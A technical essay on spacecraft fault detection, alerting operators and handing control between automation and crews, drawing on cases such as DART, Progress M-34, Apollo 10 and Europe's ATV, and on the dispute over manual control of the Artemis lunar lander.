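A second check also takes time. In the earlier example of a docking with a thruster stuck open, a slow takeover left the crew 9 seconds to spare, so waiting 10 seconds for a second check would use all of that margin. In a fast emergency, the software might start a prepared safe action after one alarm. In a slow one, it might wait for a second check before calling someone.

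How many false calls to accept depends on what they cost. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *M* the harm from missing a real emergency and *F* the cost of a false call, then calling is worthwhile when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If missing an emergency is 500 times as bad as making a false call (again an illustrative figure), the break-even value of *p* is 1/501, or about 0.2%. As long as someone answers, a call with a 9% chance of being real is therefore well worth making.

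People may stop answering alarms that are usually false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that about nine in ten participants in a laboratory task roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. If controllers did the same and could not tell real calls from false ones, they would answer about 9 of the 99 emergencies that a single check detected. Two checks that had to agree would detect one fewer emergency, but controllers would answer about 89 of the 98.

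Professionals may not behave like this. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, of which about 45% were false. It found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded more slowly. But these controllers were already watching the aircraft and often acted before the alert. An engineer called at home at night has no current picture of the spacecraft to check the call against, and a system in which 91% of calls are false has about twice the false-alert rate of the one studied. Designers should assume that frequent false calls will make operators respond to fewer calls, and test how large the drop is with their own operators.

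### What the message should contain

Suppose a cargo ship is waiting at a hold point near a station and its two distance sensors disagree. An alert might contain the following, with all the details invented for illustration:

| What the operator needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| What is wrong | The laser and radio distances differ by 12 metres, and the gap is growing |
| How strong the evidence is | An 80% chance that the laser is faulty |
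| What happens without an answer | The ship backs away at 14:20 |
| When an answer is due | A command must leave the control centre by 14:17 |
| Which options are open | Stay at the hold point, back away now, or continue using the radio distance; the last option closes at 14:10 |

An alert that reported only the fault would leave controllers to work out the rest, including what the spacecraft would do next, while time ran down. They might rush to prevent a collision that the spacecraft was about to avoid by itself, or wait for it to back away when its software had no instruction to do so.

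The strength of the evidence shown to operators has to account for how rare emergencies are. In the earlier example, the detector caught 99% of emergencies, but each alarm had only a 9% chance of being real. The spacecraft should show the 9%, because operators who saw 99% would badly overestimate the danger.

The deadline should also allow for signal delay. For example, a spacecraft ten light-minutes from Earth might have a battery that will reach its limit in 120 minutes. The alert takes 10 minutes to arrive, the command takes 10 minutes to travel back, and the spacecraft needs 30 minutes to carry it out. Operators therefore have 120 − 10 − 10 − 30 = 70 minutes to respond after receiving the alert. If the alert included only the 120-minute figure, they could easily plan to answer too late.

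Operators will usually want supporting data with the call, but a distant spacecraft can send only a little at a time. Deep Space 1 sent a summary of events first, then detailed readings from the sensor that had crossed a limit and from related sensors, and finally routine data. The detailed readings were two minutes apart, which the engineers found too coarse, so they planned to take them every six seconds in the next version of the software.

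### Showing operators why the software acted

When a spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands, engineers can predict what it should do and compare that with its data. A planner makes this harder because many schedules may satisfy the same goals. An operator who sees an unexpected schedule must work out whether the spacecraft has a fault or has sensibly adapted to something. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, add that the spacecraft may not have enough bandwidth to send the pictures and internal data behind each choice.

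One proposal is for engineers to simulate many possible outcomes before sending the spacecraft its goals. When data comes back, operators would find the simulations closest to what happened and look for differences. Software on the ground can also estimate missing values by comparing explanations. For example, if a magnetic field reading jumps in a way that is very unlikely under the field model, the software can test whether a faulty sensor would explain the data better.

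Over three days, six participants used mock-ups of these tools on an imaginary mission to Neptune. They planned observations of a new plume on Neptune's moon Triton, then studied the results. In the scenario, the spacecraft photographed the new plume but captured only the less important of the features already in the plan, because its camera reset. The participants generally completed the tasks. One engineer thought the simulations could indicate, before the spacecraft's full record arrived, which plan it had chosen. Another participant did almost all of the analysis with the timeline, the resource graph and short warning messages, which suggests that an alert should link directly to these displays.

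The study is weak evidence that explanations help in an emergency. A facilitator operated the mock-ups for the six participants, two of whom belonged to the research team, and no comparison group worked without the tools. The study also did not test whether people could reach a correct decision before a deadline.

In their later work, Castano and colleagues designed a tool that shows what the planner scheduled, what the spacecraft did, and where its condition differed from the planner's predictions. They also suggested sending compact snapshots of the planner's internal state to Earth. They left FDIR explanation tools for future work, even though an operator responding to an emergency will often need to know which part FDIR has switched off and why.

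### Getting the message to someone

Large antennas for receiving data from deep space are expensive and in demand, so a spacecraft may spend days without contact. Deep Space 1 tested a cheaper method, in which the spacecraft sends a simple radio tone that tells the ground how urgently it needs contact:

| Signal | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No need to send engineering data | Everything is working normally |
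| Interesting | Make contact when convenient | A device has reset to clear an error |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time | Memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | The spacecraft cannot recover without immediate help | A critical part has failed |
| No tone | Unclear | The antenna is pointing away from Earth, or a fault has stopped the transmission |

Each message used a different pair of radio frequencies. The receiver could add up a faint signal over many minutes, so a smaller antenna could detect a tone when the signal was too weak to carry data. Four levels also let the designers set several alarm thresholds, so an event with weak evidence or mild consequences could wait for working hours.

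In three tests in April 1999, the onboard software set the tone and the engineer on the ground identified it without being told what to expect. The experiment did not show whether the spacecraft would call correctly in a real emergency. Its designers meant the urgent tone to start when a fault the software couldn't correct put the spacecraft into standby mode, but they never enabled that function.

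Some calls also had to wait, because the probe transmitted tones only at scheduled times, for about 30 minutes. Continuous transmission would have taken power from its ion engine. With weekly contact alone, an engine shutdown just after a contact could go unnoticed for a week, and the mission had only a few weeks of thrust to spare. DeCoste and colleagues estimated that tones between contacts would reduce the delay to a few days or less. They also expected the cost of antenna time to fall from $29,198 to $10,950 every four weeks.

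Once a signal reaches Earth, the ground system has to alert a person. The Deep Space 1 team received its tones by email or pager. DeCoste and colleagues suggested that a fully automatic system should work through a list of team members until one acknowledged the message. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering within 10 minutes. Contacting three people in turn leaves a 0.8% chance (0.2³) that nobody has answered after 30 minutes. Contacting all three at once gives the same chance after 10 minutes but disturbs three people for every false call. Neither method helps if the paging service fails, so the system should repeat the message through another channel.

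An acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen the alert. The spacecraft should keep counting down to its default action until it receives a valid command, in case that person cannot solve the problem in time.

NASA launched the Carruthers observatory in September 2025 to study the outermost part of Earth's atmosphere. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (Craig, Immel and colleagues, 2026) reports that software on the ground automatically checks the spacecraft's data against limits and notifies on-call operators of problems. Carruthers orbits up to 1.7 million kilometres from Earth, so its signals arrive in less than six seconds. But it normally has only about 12 hours of contact a week, and the ground cannot check data it hasn't received. If a measurement crosses a critical limit, the spacecraft therefore protects itself first, by turning toward the Sun and, if necessary,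 entering safe mode.

Silence is harder to deal with because frozen software cannot send an alert. Freed and colleagues describe a different experiment on Deep Space 1, in which a timing error stopped part of a controller called Remote Agent. If a spacecraft regularly signals that everything is normal, operators can notice such a failure when the signal stops. Engineers considered a simpler scheme for the space telescope SIRTF, in which the telescope would send a tone only when it needed help. This would have cut the longest wait for news of a fault from 12 hours to 2, but operators who heard nothing could not have known whether the telescope was healthy or too badly damaged to transmit.

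A missing signal can also be a false alarm. During the tests on Deep Space 1, high winds stopped the receiving antenna several times, and once engineers had the wrong frequency. If the time budget allows, operators should try again with another antenna before concluding that the spacecraft has failed.

### When the spacecraft has the wrong position

All these methods depend on the spacecraft having some evidence that it is in trouble. On 15 April 2005, NASA's experimental spacecraft DART collided with the satellite it was supposed to approach. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* gives the sequence of errors:

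1. DART's software continually estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared them with satellite navigation (GPS) measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded its estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver.
2. That receiver gave a speed that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The new estimate therefore started with an error, drifted away from the measurements and triggered another reset.
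3. A late change to the software had made it rely too heavily on its own estimates, so they never settled on the right values. The resets continued about every three minutes.
4. As DART approached the satellite, a more precise sensor provided its direction but not its distance. To turn on the distance measurements, DART had to pass within 6.3 metres of a point 200 metres behind the satellite. It missed this zone by less than 2 metres.

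DART was approaching the satellite at 1.5 metres per second when it hit, but its navigation data showed it 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. Its collision avoidance software had started 83 seconds before impact, but could not act effectively because it relied on the same wrong data as the ordinary guidance.

A fixed limit on the GPS error would not necessarily have caught the problem. The actual error was 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to 108 metres over three minutes if uncorrected. The design requirements allowed up to 2 metres per second, although the software could not handle an error that large. A low-propellant limit triggered only nearly four minutes after the collision. The trigger was also false, because the software had overestimated DART's propellant use and about 30% remained.

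The resets, at one every three minutes, were a better warning. The software treated each one as a routine correction, but their repetition should have cast doubt on the position estimate. An alarm after three resets in ten minutes, for example, could have been triggered without knowing the correct position. High propellant use was another clue that did not depend on knowing the position.

The ground crew noticed irregularities in DART's navigation system before the spacecraft began its close approach, and then saw that it was using far too much propellant. They could not intervene because its designers had given it no way to receive commands. The designers considered this appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy.

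## Passing control to a human and back

Unlike DART, most spacecraft can receive commands, but a working radio link doesn't make a handover safe. The operator also has to know what the vehicle is doing and what it will do next, and exactly one party must be flying it at any moment. A complete handover has six steps:

1. The automation brings the vehicle to a state that can wait.
2. It sends the operator its condition and a list of the actions it is due to take.
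3. The operator checks the controls and displays, then accepts.
4. Control passes to one party only.
5. Both sides confirm the change.
6. The operator has a planned way to give control back.

The docking of Progress MS-33 in March 2026 followed most of this sequence. The day before, Kud-Sverchkov and another cosmonaut set up the TORU panel and trained on it, according to NASA's *Cargo Headed to Station, Week Begins with Science Prep and Maintenance* (2026). The ship was to fly itself to within 200 metres of the station before he took over. Zak (2026), in *Progress MS-33*, gives the times:

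| Moscow time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 16:05 | Kud-Sverchkov tests TORU while the ship is still flying itself |
| About 16:25 | The ship finishes circling to the right side of the station and begins to hold its position; the crew switches to TORU |
| About four minutes later | Mission control clears the crew to approach |
| Just before contact | The ship makes a short stop 3 metres from the port |
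| 16:40:47 | Contact |

Mission control had planned another hold at 30 metres but cancelled it during the approach. The crew could easily accept the change because the ship was moving slowly and they already had control.

### What goes wrong when a step is missing

An operator who takes over a vehicle mid-manoeuvre has to fly it before understanding what it is doing. Some Starliner operations require controllers to leave the automatic sequence, do something by hand and then resume the sequence. Dempsey and colleagues explain that because this transition is complex, these operations are done only in quiet periods, such as coasting, and not during a rendezvous burn.

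In September 1988, two cosmonauts nearly died because a handover to manual control left out the list of pending actions. *Less Than a Minute to Disaster. And a Lesson from Dzhanibekov*, by the cosmonaut Alexander Misurkin (2026), describes how Vladimir Lyakhov and Abdul Ahad Mohmand were returning from the Mir space station in a Soyuz capsule. Mission control had loaded a program with the wrong braking burn, and the engine stopped after seven seconds. Lyakhov restarted it by hand several times. But the engine's shutdown had also started a timer that would separate the capsule from the module containing its engine and oxygen, and nothing drew his attention to it. With about a minute left, the ship regained radio contact, controllers saw the problem, and Lyakhov blocked the separation on their instruction. Procedure required him to shut down the computer and stop every active operation before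 doing anything else, and he later called his decision a mistake. A display of the running timer would have given him a much better chance of avoiding it.

Before accepting control, the operator must check that everything needed to fly the spacecraft is working. On 4 March 1997, Russian controllers tested TORU at long range by giving Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of Mir, control of a Progress ship 8 kilometres away. The main command link failed and a backup replaced it, but the picture from the ship's camera never appeared on his screen. *Collision in Space*, a human-factors study from a NASA laboratory, reports that he abandoned the docking and steered the ship away using what the crew could see through the windows. The crew's guesses of the miss distance ranged from 30 to 200 metres. If the handover had required a working picture, the automation would have kept flying the ship.

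If two parties have control at once, they can work against each other. Suppose an astronaut slows an approaching ship from 0.07 to 0.03 metres per second because something looks wrong (illustrative figures). Software that is still set to hold 0.07 fires the thrusters to speed the ship back up, and the astronaut brakes again. Each firing uses propellant, and from the cabin the software's correction looks like a thruster stuck open.

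When control passes from one party to another, both need to know who has it. In January 1994, Tsibliyev was flying a Soyuz around Mir to photograph the station when the craft struck it twice, two seconds apart. The Soyuz had two hand controllers for braking and acceleration, one in the cabin where he sat and one in the next module. According to ESA, the collision happened because somebody had left the controller in the next module switched on, which disabled his. He could still steer with a separate lever, and used it to avoid the station's solar panels and antennas. A light on each controller showing whether it was active would have revealed the problem before he needed to brake.

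Returning control to the automation is risky because its plan may be out of date. Starliner's software starts many actions when a condition is met, such as reaching a set distance from the station or a set time since the last action. If an astronaut flies the capsule by hand for ten minutes, some of those times will have passed, and the capsule may already be closer to the station than the distance set for the next action. Controllers can order the software to skip a condition it is stuck on. In a safer design, the software would make a new plan from the vehicle's present position and show it to the crew before resuming control.

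### What it costs to wait

MS-33 waited four minutes before its final approach. By the equation used earlier for Cygnus, a ship that held 200 metres directly above a station for that long would use enough propellant to change its velocity by about 0.18 metres per second. Over an hour, the figure would be 2.8 metres per second. The propellant a ship needs to hold its position is proportional to its distance above the station. A ship directly ahead of or behind the station, on the same orbit, needs almost none.

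An operator who flies by camera also needs light. A spacecraft at the station's height spends up to 36 minutes of each 93-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. MS-33 took about 12 minutes from clearance to contact. If, for example, the Sun set 20 minutes after a similar hold began, the operator would have 8 minutes to decide. An operator who missed that deadline would have to hold until the next sunrise, 56 minutes after the hold began, and would use about 2.6 metres per second of delta-v in total.

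Radio coverage can set an earlier deadline than lighting or propellant. If the crew needs mission control's permission to proceed, the hold and the approach that follows must fit within one period of radio contact. A vehicle that begins its hold near the end of that period may have to wait for the next one.

A lunar lander has very little time to wait for a human decision during descent. Hovering uses 1.62 metres per second of velocity change every second, so a one-minute discussion would use about 97 metres per second, far more than a ship would use to hold near a station for a day. Designers can schedule a handover in orbit, before the descent begins. After that, a crew that might have to take over must follow the flight closely all the way down.

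### Letting the human choose the goal

An operator can also take only partial control, choosing what the vehicle should do while the automation works out how to do it. Starliner's controllers prepared complete sequences for actions such as circling the station, stopping a rendezvous to wait in a safe orbit, or making an emergency landing. The crew, the ground or the software can switch the capsule from one sequence to another. For the 2019 test flight, controllers planned to demonstrate an abort by switching to the abort sequence far from the station, then ordering the capsule back to its normal plan.

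This suits the way many engineers expect people and spacecraft to work together. The professionals Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed for *Robot, Take the Joystick* valued human judgement about the whole situation, but some distrusted human piloting. One did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". Another was reluctant to trust operators until they had a feel for how objects move in orbit, where slowing down can make a spacecraft drop lower and pull ahead. Operators don't need that skill to order a spacecraft to wait in a safe orbit.

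The software still has to check that the chosen goal is possible. If an astronaut selects a parking orbit that would take more propellant than the ship has, the software should reject the order and list the orbits the ship can reach. It should also display the path it intends to take, because a reasonable goal may require a burn that briefly brings the ship closer to the station.

Partial handover fails when the fault is in something the automation needs to carry out the order. DART's software would have carried out an order to hold position using the same wrong estimate that led to its collision. MS-33 had lost an antenna that its automatic docking system needed, so Kud-Sverchkov had to fly it himself. A vehicle that people may have to rescue from a navigation fault therefore needs full manual control and a source of information that doesn't share the fault.

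### If the link fails halfway

If the link fails after a controller sends a message accepting control but before a reply arrives, the controller can't tell whether the vehicle received the message. The vehicle may be waiting for commands that cannot reach it, or the automation may still be flying. Adding another acknowledgement doesn't remove the doubt, because the link could lose that message too.

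One solution from computing is to lend control for a few seconds at a time. The operator's console sends a short message every second, and the vehicle replies to each one. With illustrative limits, it might work like this:

- If four seconds pass after the console sends the last message that received a reply, it locks the hand controller, stops sending messages and tells the operator that control is returning to the automation.
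- If the vehicle receives no message for six seconds, the automation takes over.

The console releases control first, so nobody has control for six seconds, but two parties never have it at the same time. In six seconds, a ship closing at 0.07 metres per second coasts 0.42 metres, and one closing at 6.5 metres per second coasts 39 metres. A designer could therefore allow a longer interruption during a slow final approach than during a fast approach from several kilometres away.

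The vehicle also needs a default action that it can still carry out. If the crew took control because the docking sensors failed, the automation cannot finish the docking when the link drops. The vehicle could instead make a preset burn away from the station, using only its gyroscopes to point itself and its clock to time the burn.

### The Progress M-34 collision

Russian controllers repeated the long-range TORU test on 25 June 1997 with another cargo ship, Progress M-34, which NASA documents call Progress 234. They did so partly because Progress normally docked using Kurs, a Ukrainian radar system whose price was rising and whose supply was uncertain after the breakup of the Soviet Union. Crews had previously used TORU within about 200 metres of the station. The flight rules required crews to abandon a docking if Kurs failed more than a kilometre away, but this test would start at 6 kilometres.

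Controllers thought the Kurs radar might have interfered with the camera signal in March, so they switched the radar off. This left Tsibliyev without readings of distance and closing speed. The crew had hand-held laser rangefinders but couldn't see the ship through a window when they needed to use them. Tsibliyev had to judge the ship's approach from its camera picture, comparing the size of Mir with a grid on the screen to decide when to brake.

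The ship was also closing too fast when he took over, at an estimated 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5.0. An image grows in inverse proportion to distance, so it is possible to calculate how much the extra speed would have changed the picture. The table assumes a constant speed:

| Distance at the start | Growth of the image in 30 seconds at 5.0 m/s | Growth at 6.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
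| 6,000 metres | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 3,000 metres | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 metres | 17.6% | 24.2% |

At 3 kilometres, half a minute of excess speed made Mir's image less than 2% larger than it should have been. Tsibliyev had to notice this on a low-contrast screen while the ship's camera pointed down at moving clouds. In NASA's *Progress Collision*, he recalls that Mir "looked very similar to the clouds below it". He also had to keep turning the ship to hold Mir in view. Turning moved the picture much as sideways drift would, and it could add to the ship's forward speed.

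*Collision in Space* puts the start of his continuous braking at about 250 metres, roughly a minute before the ship hit at about 3 metres per second. If the braking was steady, those figures imply a starting speed of about 5.33 metres per second and a deceleration of 0.0389 metres per second squared. The distance needed to stop would have been:

5.33² / (2 × 0.0389) ≈ 365 metres

By this estimate, he began braking about 22 seconds too late to stop. Michael Foale, the American astronaut on board, gives a matching account in *We talk with astronaut Michael Foale about the 1997 space station Mir*, saying the ship was moving too fast for the one set of thrusters in use to stop it.

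The ship could have missed the station without stopping. If its thrusters could push it sideways as hard as they slowed it down, moving 20 metres to one side (an illustrative clearance) would take about 32 seconds. At 5.33 metres per second, the ship would travel about 170 metres in that time. He could therefore have avoided the station by steering away instead, as late as about 15 seconds after he started braking. This estimate is rough because the ship was also drifting sideways on a curved path. Simulations after the accident showed that the ship would also have missed the station if he had made many other manoeuvres, or none. His last commands show no sign that he was trying to abandon the docking.

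The ship damaged a solar panel and punctured Mir's Spektr module. The crew had about 28 minutes before falling air pressure would have forced them to leave. They sealed off the module in about 11 minutes.

Energia, the company that ran Mir, put most of the blame on Tsibliyev. Valery Ryumin, speaking for the company at a NASA review that September, said that the commander braked late, failed to cancel the sideways speed and continued the approach at 400 metres although the ship was moving too fast (*Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR*, 1997). By the calculation above, Tsibliyev then had about seven seconds left to begin a full stop. Ryumin conceded that staff on the ground had also erred by relying on Tsibliyev's good simulator results and agreeing to leave the flight engineer out of the operation. He also accepted that the test had needed further restrictions to be safe.

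The design of the test seems to have contributed more to the collision than Energia's account suggests. Tsibliyev had last practised on a simulator four months earlier, had taken two days off since then and had slept badly for two weeks. Part of the cosmonauts' pay depended on completing planned tasks, so refusing a handover could reduce their pay. When other cosmonauts later tried a similar approach in simulators, some missed the docking port and others hit the station. However, many of the simulated ships were badly balanced and harder to control than the real one, which weakens this evidence.

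His instructions also made it hard to stop the test. The ship was already closing fast when he took control, and controllers had told him to save propellant. With Kurs off, he had no automatic docking system to return control to. If a rule had required him to turn the ship away at a set distance unless someone had measured its speed, the approach would have ended while the ship could still easily avoid a collision.

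### The Apollo 10 guidance switch

In May 1969, Thomas Stafford and Eugene Cernan flew Apollo 10's lunar module close to the Moon's surface to rehearse a landing. Before returning to the command module, they had to drop the lower half of their craft, a step called staging. They planned to do this with the backup computer, the abort guidance system, in control and its mode switch set to "attitude hold", which kept the craft pointing in the same direction. The other setting, "auto", would turn the craft to face the command module.

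NASA's *Apollo 10 Mission Report* reconstructs what happened from recorded data:

| Time relative to staging | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4 minutes before | The crew checks that the mode switch is on attitude hold |
| 51 seconds before | The crew begins setting the controls so that the craft will obey the backup computer |
| About 46 seconds before | The mode changes to auto for 3 seconds, and the craft starts to turn |
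| About 4 seconds before | The mode changes to auto again |
| Staging | The lighter craft turns much faster |
| 7 seconds after | The main computer's mode switch also moves to auto |
| About 24 seconds after | The crew changes to direct control, and both mode switches return to attitude hold |

The craft reached 19 degrees per second in pitch and more than 25 in roll and yaw. The crew tried to counter the rotation, but the computer's steering commands were too strong, and the craft settled facing the command module, as the auto setting required.

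NASA investigated whether the switch or its wiring had failed. A switch failure would have required two internal contacts to move together, and a wiring failure would have required several specific kinds of damage in one bundle. NASA concluded that the crew had moved the switch by accident, and then moved it to auto again while dealing with a false reading from the yaw gyroscope.

In a popular version of the story, Cernan set the switch to attitude hold and Stafford, not realising this, flipped it back to auto. Obviousman (2009), a member of a space collectors' forum, recounts this version with some doubts, and NASA's report does not identify who moved the switch. AmericaSpace's *Down Among 'Em* (2019) adds that the men had rehearsed the procedure a hundred times, but their bulky suits made it hard to hit the right switches.

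Whoever moved the switch, the crew lost track of what they had told the computer to do. They had a warning about 40 seconds before the violent motion, when the craft spent three seconds in auto, but the false gyroscope reading gave them another explanation for trouble. A message such as "turning to face the command module" would have been easier to connect with the movement than the position of a small switch. It would also help if each crew member announced mode changes and the other repeated them back. Providing a separate button for each mode prevents two people from cancelling each other's change, as they would if both flipped a single switch. If both press "hold", the craft stays in hold.

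### Whether crews must be able to take control

People were at the controls in both of these cases, yet NASA requires crewed vehicles to offer manual control in every phase of flight, in addition to automatic control. On 10 March 2026, NASA's Inspector General reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether the version of Starship meant to land astronauts on the Moon met this requirement. NASA's tracking showed the risk getting worse, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026).

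SpaceX has acknowledged the requirement and committed to meeting it, according to *NASA audit exposes gaps in Artemis lunar lander safety testing* (2026), but there is a dispute over whether its proposed way of landing satisfies the requirement's intent. The Inspector General wanted a solution before the critical design review, when a project settles its detailed design. Without one, automation could become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make late and expensive changes. The Inspector General thought this pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver. Blue Origin, which is building another lander, had not yet made its main decisions about manual control.

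NASA had already granted SpaceX a waiver for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the space station. All of Crew Dragon's dockings have been automatic, according to ArcaMax. But SpaceX had flown the cargo version for years before carrying people, and Starship's lander will have no such record. Their abort options also differ. If Dragon's position estimate becomes unreliable, it can back away and try again the next day, as the cargo ship did in 2017, whereas a lander close to the surface has to climb or land within seconds.

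The Inspector General argues that manual control is "part of an essential crew survival strategy". NASA cannot rescue a crew stranded on the Moon. The ground near the lunar south pole slopes by up to 20 degrees in places, and NASA limits the lander's tilt to 8 degrees, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. Starship is 171 feet (52 metres) tall and could tip over. A crew able to steer might avoid a slope that the software had misjudged.

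Experience with other vehicles supports keeping an option for humans to take control. Dempsey and colleagues argue that flexibility is often critical because situations arise in flight that nobody foresaw during design. A manual burn commanded from the ground saved Starliner's 2019 flight from an unstable orbit. Manual control also helped Starliner's astronauts on the crewed flight of 2024, although restoring the failed thrusters required them to keep their hands off the controls. NASA had Starliner's crew release the parachutes after landing because it feared software might release them too early.

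Engineers who favour automation told Smith and colleagues that people will often do worse than the software. They worried that operators would waste propellant, choose a riskier manoeuvre or leave the vehicle in a state from which the automation could not continue. Their comments were about space robots in general, but each problem could arise in a lunar landing, where propellant is short. Manual control also adds controls, modes and transitions that can fail or confuse the crew. According to Dempsey and colleagues, designing Starliner to move smoothly between fully automatic and fully manual flight caused several challenges.

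The time budget partly supports both sides. In the earlier example of a fault 20 seconds before touchdown, a crew on board would have 13 seconds to understand and decide, compared with 10.4 for controllers on Earth. Thirteen seconds is easily enough for an average takeover of 2.7 seconds, but not for one of 25.7 seconds. Manual control could therefore help a crew that had followed the descent closely and practised recently, but it would be of little use to passengers who looked up only when an alarm sounded.

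What the crew can see also matters. Starship's cabin is near the top of the vehicle, so a pilot would probably depend on cameras and instruments to judge the ground below. If these use the same sensors as the landing software, a faulty sensor will give both the pilot and the software wrong data, and the pilot will be in much the same position as Tsibliyev without his radar. NASA should ask for an independent measure of height and speed as well as a hand controller.

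Partial control might be a compromise. The crew could choose another landing spot or order a climb back to orbit while the software controlled the engines and kept the lander upright. They could use their judgement about the terrain without having to balance a 52-metre vehicle by hand. Partial control would not protect the crew from faulty guidance software, so NASA would have to decide whether it met the purpose of the rule.

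The Inspector General recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers, and NASA agreed. Artemis III, previously planned as the first landing, will now test one or both landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and NASA hopes to land a crew in 2028. NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*, a later summary, still describes the two sides as disagreeing over the crew's ability to override the automation during descent.

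## Designing abort manoeuvres for each phase of flight

Overriding the automation helps a crew only if the vehicle has somewhere safer to go and a manoeuvre that takes it there. Engineers use the word "abort" for many such manoeuvres, and each works for only part of a flight:

| Phase | What an abort does | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Separates the capsule from its rocket and brings it down | Once the capsule is in orbit |
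| Distant approach to a station | Leaves the ship on a path that misses, or sends it around for another attempt | When the ship's path no longer misses the station |
| Last metres before docking | Fires the thrusters to back away | When too little room is left to stop |
| Lunar descent | Stops the descent and climbs | When the lander is too low for its speed |
| Mars entry | No abort exists | From the start |

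Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) shows how much aborts can vary within a single phase of flight. Five of these uncrewed cargo ships, each about 20 tonnes, flew to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2015. Their designers gave the station crew four ways to interrupt the last few hundred metres of the approach.

### The crew's four commands

The ATV docked automatically, and the astronauts never flew it. Two of them watched from the station's Zvezda module with a control panel that could send 16 commands (ESA, 2012). A camera on the station showed them a target on the front of the ship. According to ESA's *Rendezvous and docking*, they used this picture to judge whether the ship was inside its corridor, a funnel-shaped region that narrowed toward the docking port.

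The crew could send these commands if something went wrong:

| Command | What the ship did |
|---|---|
| HOLD | Stopped and kept its position |
| RETREAT | Backed up to a point farther from the station |
| ESCAPE | Left the area of the station |
| ABORT | Did the same as ESCAPE, using independent software and hardware |

HOLD and RETREAT kept docking possible. In a 2008 rehearsal, for example, RETREAT moved the ship back from 11 metres to 19 metres, where it could wait and try again. But both commands required the ship to estimate its position accurately and stop at a chosen point. With a faulty estimate, it might have held in the wrong place, so the crew also needed commands that simply sent it away.

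According to ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control*, if something failed while the ship was more than 20 metres away, the crew's main task was to report it to mission control. Within 20 metres, they could send the ESCAPE command themselves if the ship left its corridor or its safety system had a problem. ABORT was the last resort, for a complete failure of the main computers or the hardware that steered the ship.

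Controllers in Toulouse could see far more of the ship's data than the astronauts, who relied mostly on its position, so the controllers were more likely to choose the right action if they had enough time. Close to the station, however, the danger of waiting for them could outweigh the benefit of their better information.

With the illustrative figures from the earlier example of a thruster stuck open, a ship closing at 0.07 metres per second has 45 seconds before the point of no return if the fault begins 20 metres away, and about 176 seconds if it begins 250 metres away. A decision checked by a second person takes 70 seconds including the other delays, so it works only if the fault begins at least 44 metres away. A crew that followed ESA's rule at 30 metres would probably have acted too late for this fault. The rule was still reasonable because the ship had its own protection and didn't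 depend on the crew to stop it.

### An independent computer that could take over

Three identical computers flew the ATV and checked one another. A separate computer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit, watched the approach and compared the ship's position and the main computers' performance with data that engineers had loaded before the flight. ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) gives the sequence if it found a critical failure or an unsafe situation:

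1. It cut off the ship's main control system.
2. It commanded a collision avoidance manoeuvre, which put the ship on a safe path away from the station.
3. It turned the ship's solar panels toward the Sun and kept it in a minimal "survival" mode.

The abort manoeuvre began by cutting off the main system, because a faulty main computer could otherwise have fired thrusters that worked against the escape. The crew or the controllers in Toulouse could also start the manoeuvre by command.

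The ATV's monitor had its own software, batteries, thrusters and sensors, and shared only propellant with the rest of the spacecraft. DART lacked this separation, so its collision avoidance software used the same wrong position as its guidance. The ATV's monitor could have found such an error by comparing the main computers' behaviour with its own measurements. Its separate sensors would not have helped if a leak had emptied the shared propellant tanks.

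The monitor's software was also much smaller, with 15,000 of the ship's roughly one million lines of code. It could fly the ship away from the station but not dock it, so engineers had far fewer cases to test. The monitor had two computers, a lead and a backup that checked the lead and could replace it. Once the lead had started the manoeuvre, the backup disconnected itself so that the two could not issue competing commands.

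Most faults could be handled without the monitor. Beskow, an ESA engineer who worked on all five flights, explains in *The ESA Automated Transfer Vehicle* that the ship had to keep all its functions after one failure and remain safe for the station after a second. On the fourth flight, a faulty pressure sensor caused the ship to lose an entire chain of thrusters during its first burn toward the station, but it continued with a different set and docked. Beskow also describes how the space agencies and manufacturers filled 14 volumes with their responses to each failure in each part of the mission.

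*Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft* defines a collision avoidance manoeuvre as a fixed burn that takes the spacecraft safely away under all approach conditions. A fixed burn requires no planning during an emergency, when the planner itself may have failed. However, designers have to make one burn work for every position and speed the spacecraft might have when the burn starts.

### Passive and active safety

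A path is passively safe if the spacecraft will miss its target even if all thrust stops, and actively safe if the spacecraft can still reach a safe path with an escape manoeuvre. Passive safety protects against a total loss of power or control, while active safety requires some working thrusters, a working computer and enough time.

Passive safety is also easier to check. In *A Sampling-Based Approach to Spacecraft Autonomous Maneuvering with Safety Specifications*, Starek, Barbee and Pavone count the cases a designer must consider for an escape manoeuvre. A spacecraft with 12 thrusters, up to two of which might fail, has 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 combinations of working and failed thrusters. The escape has to work for each combination, at every moment when a failure could occur. To check passive safety, the designer needs only one calculation for each moment, with all the thrusters off.

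Starek and colleagues prefer active safety for their planner because requiring a safe drift path rules out many approaches from which a spacecraft could have escaped. They reduce the work by choosing one escape manoeuvre for each position and testing whether the remaining thrusters could carry it out.

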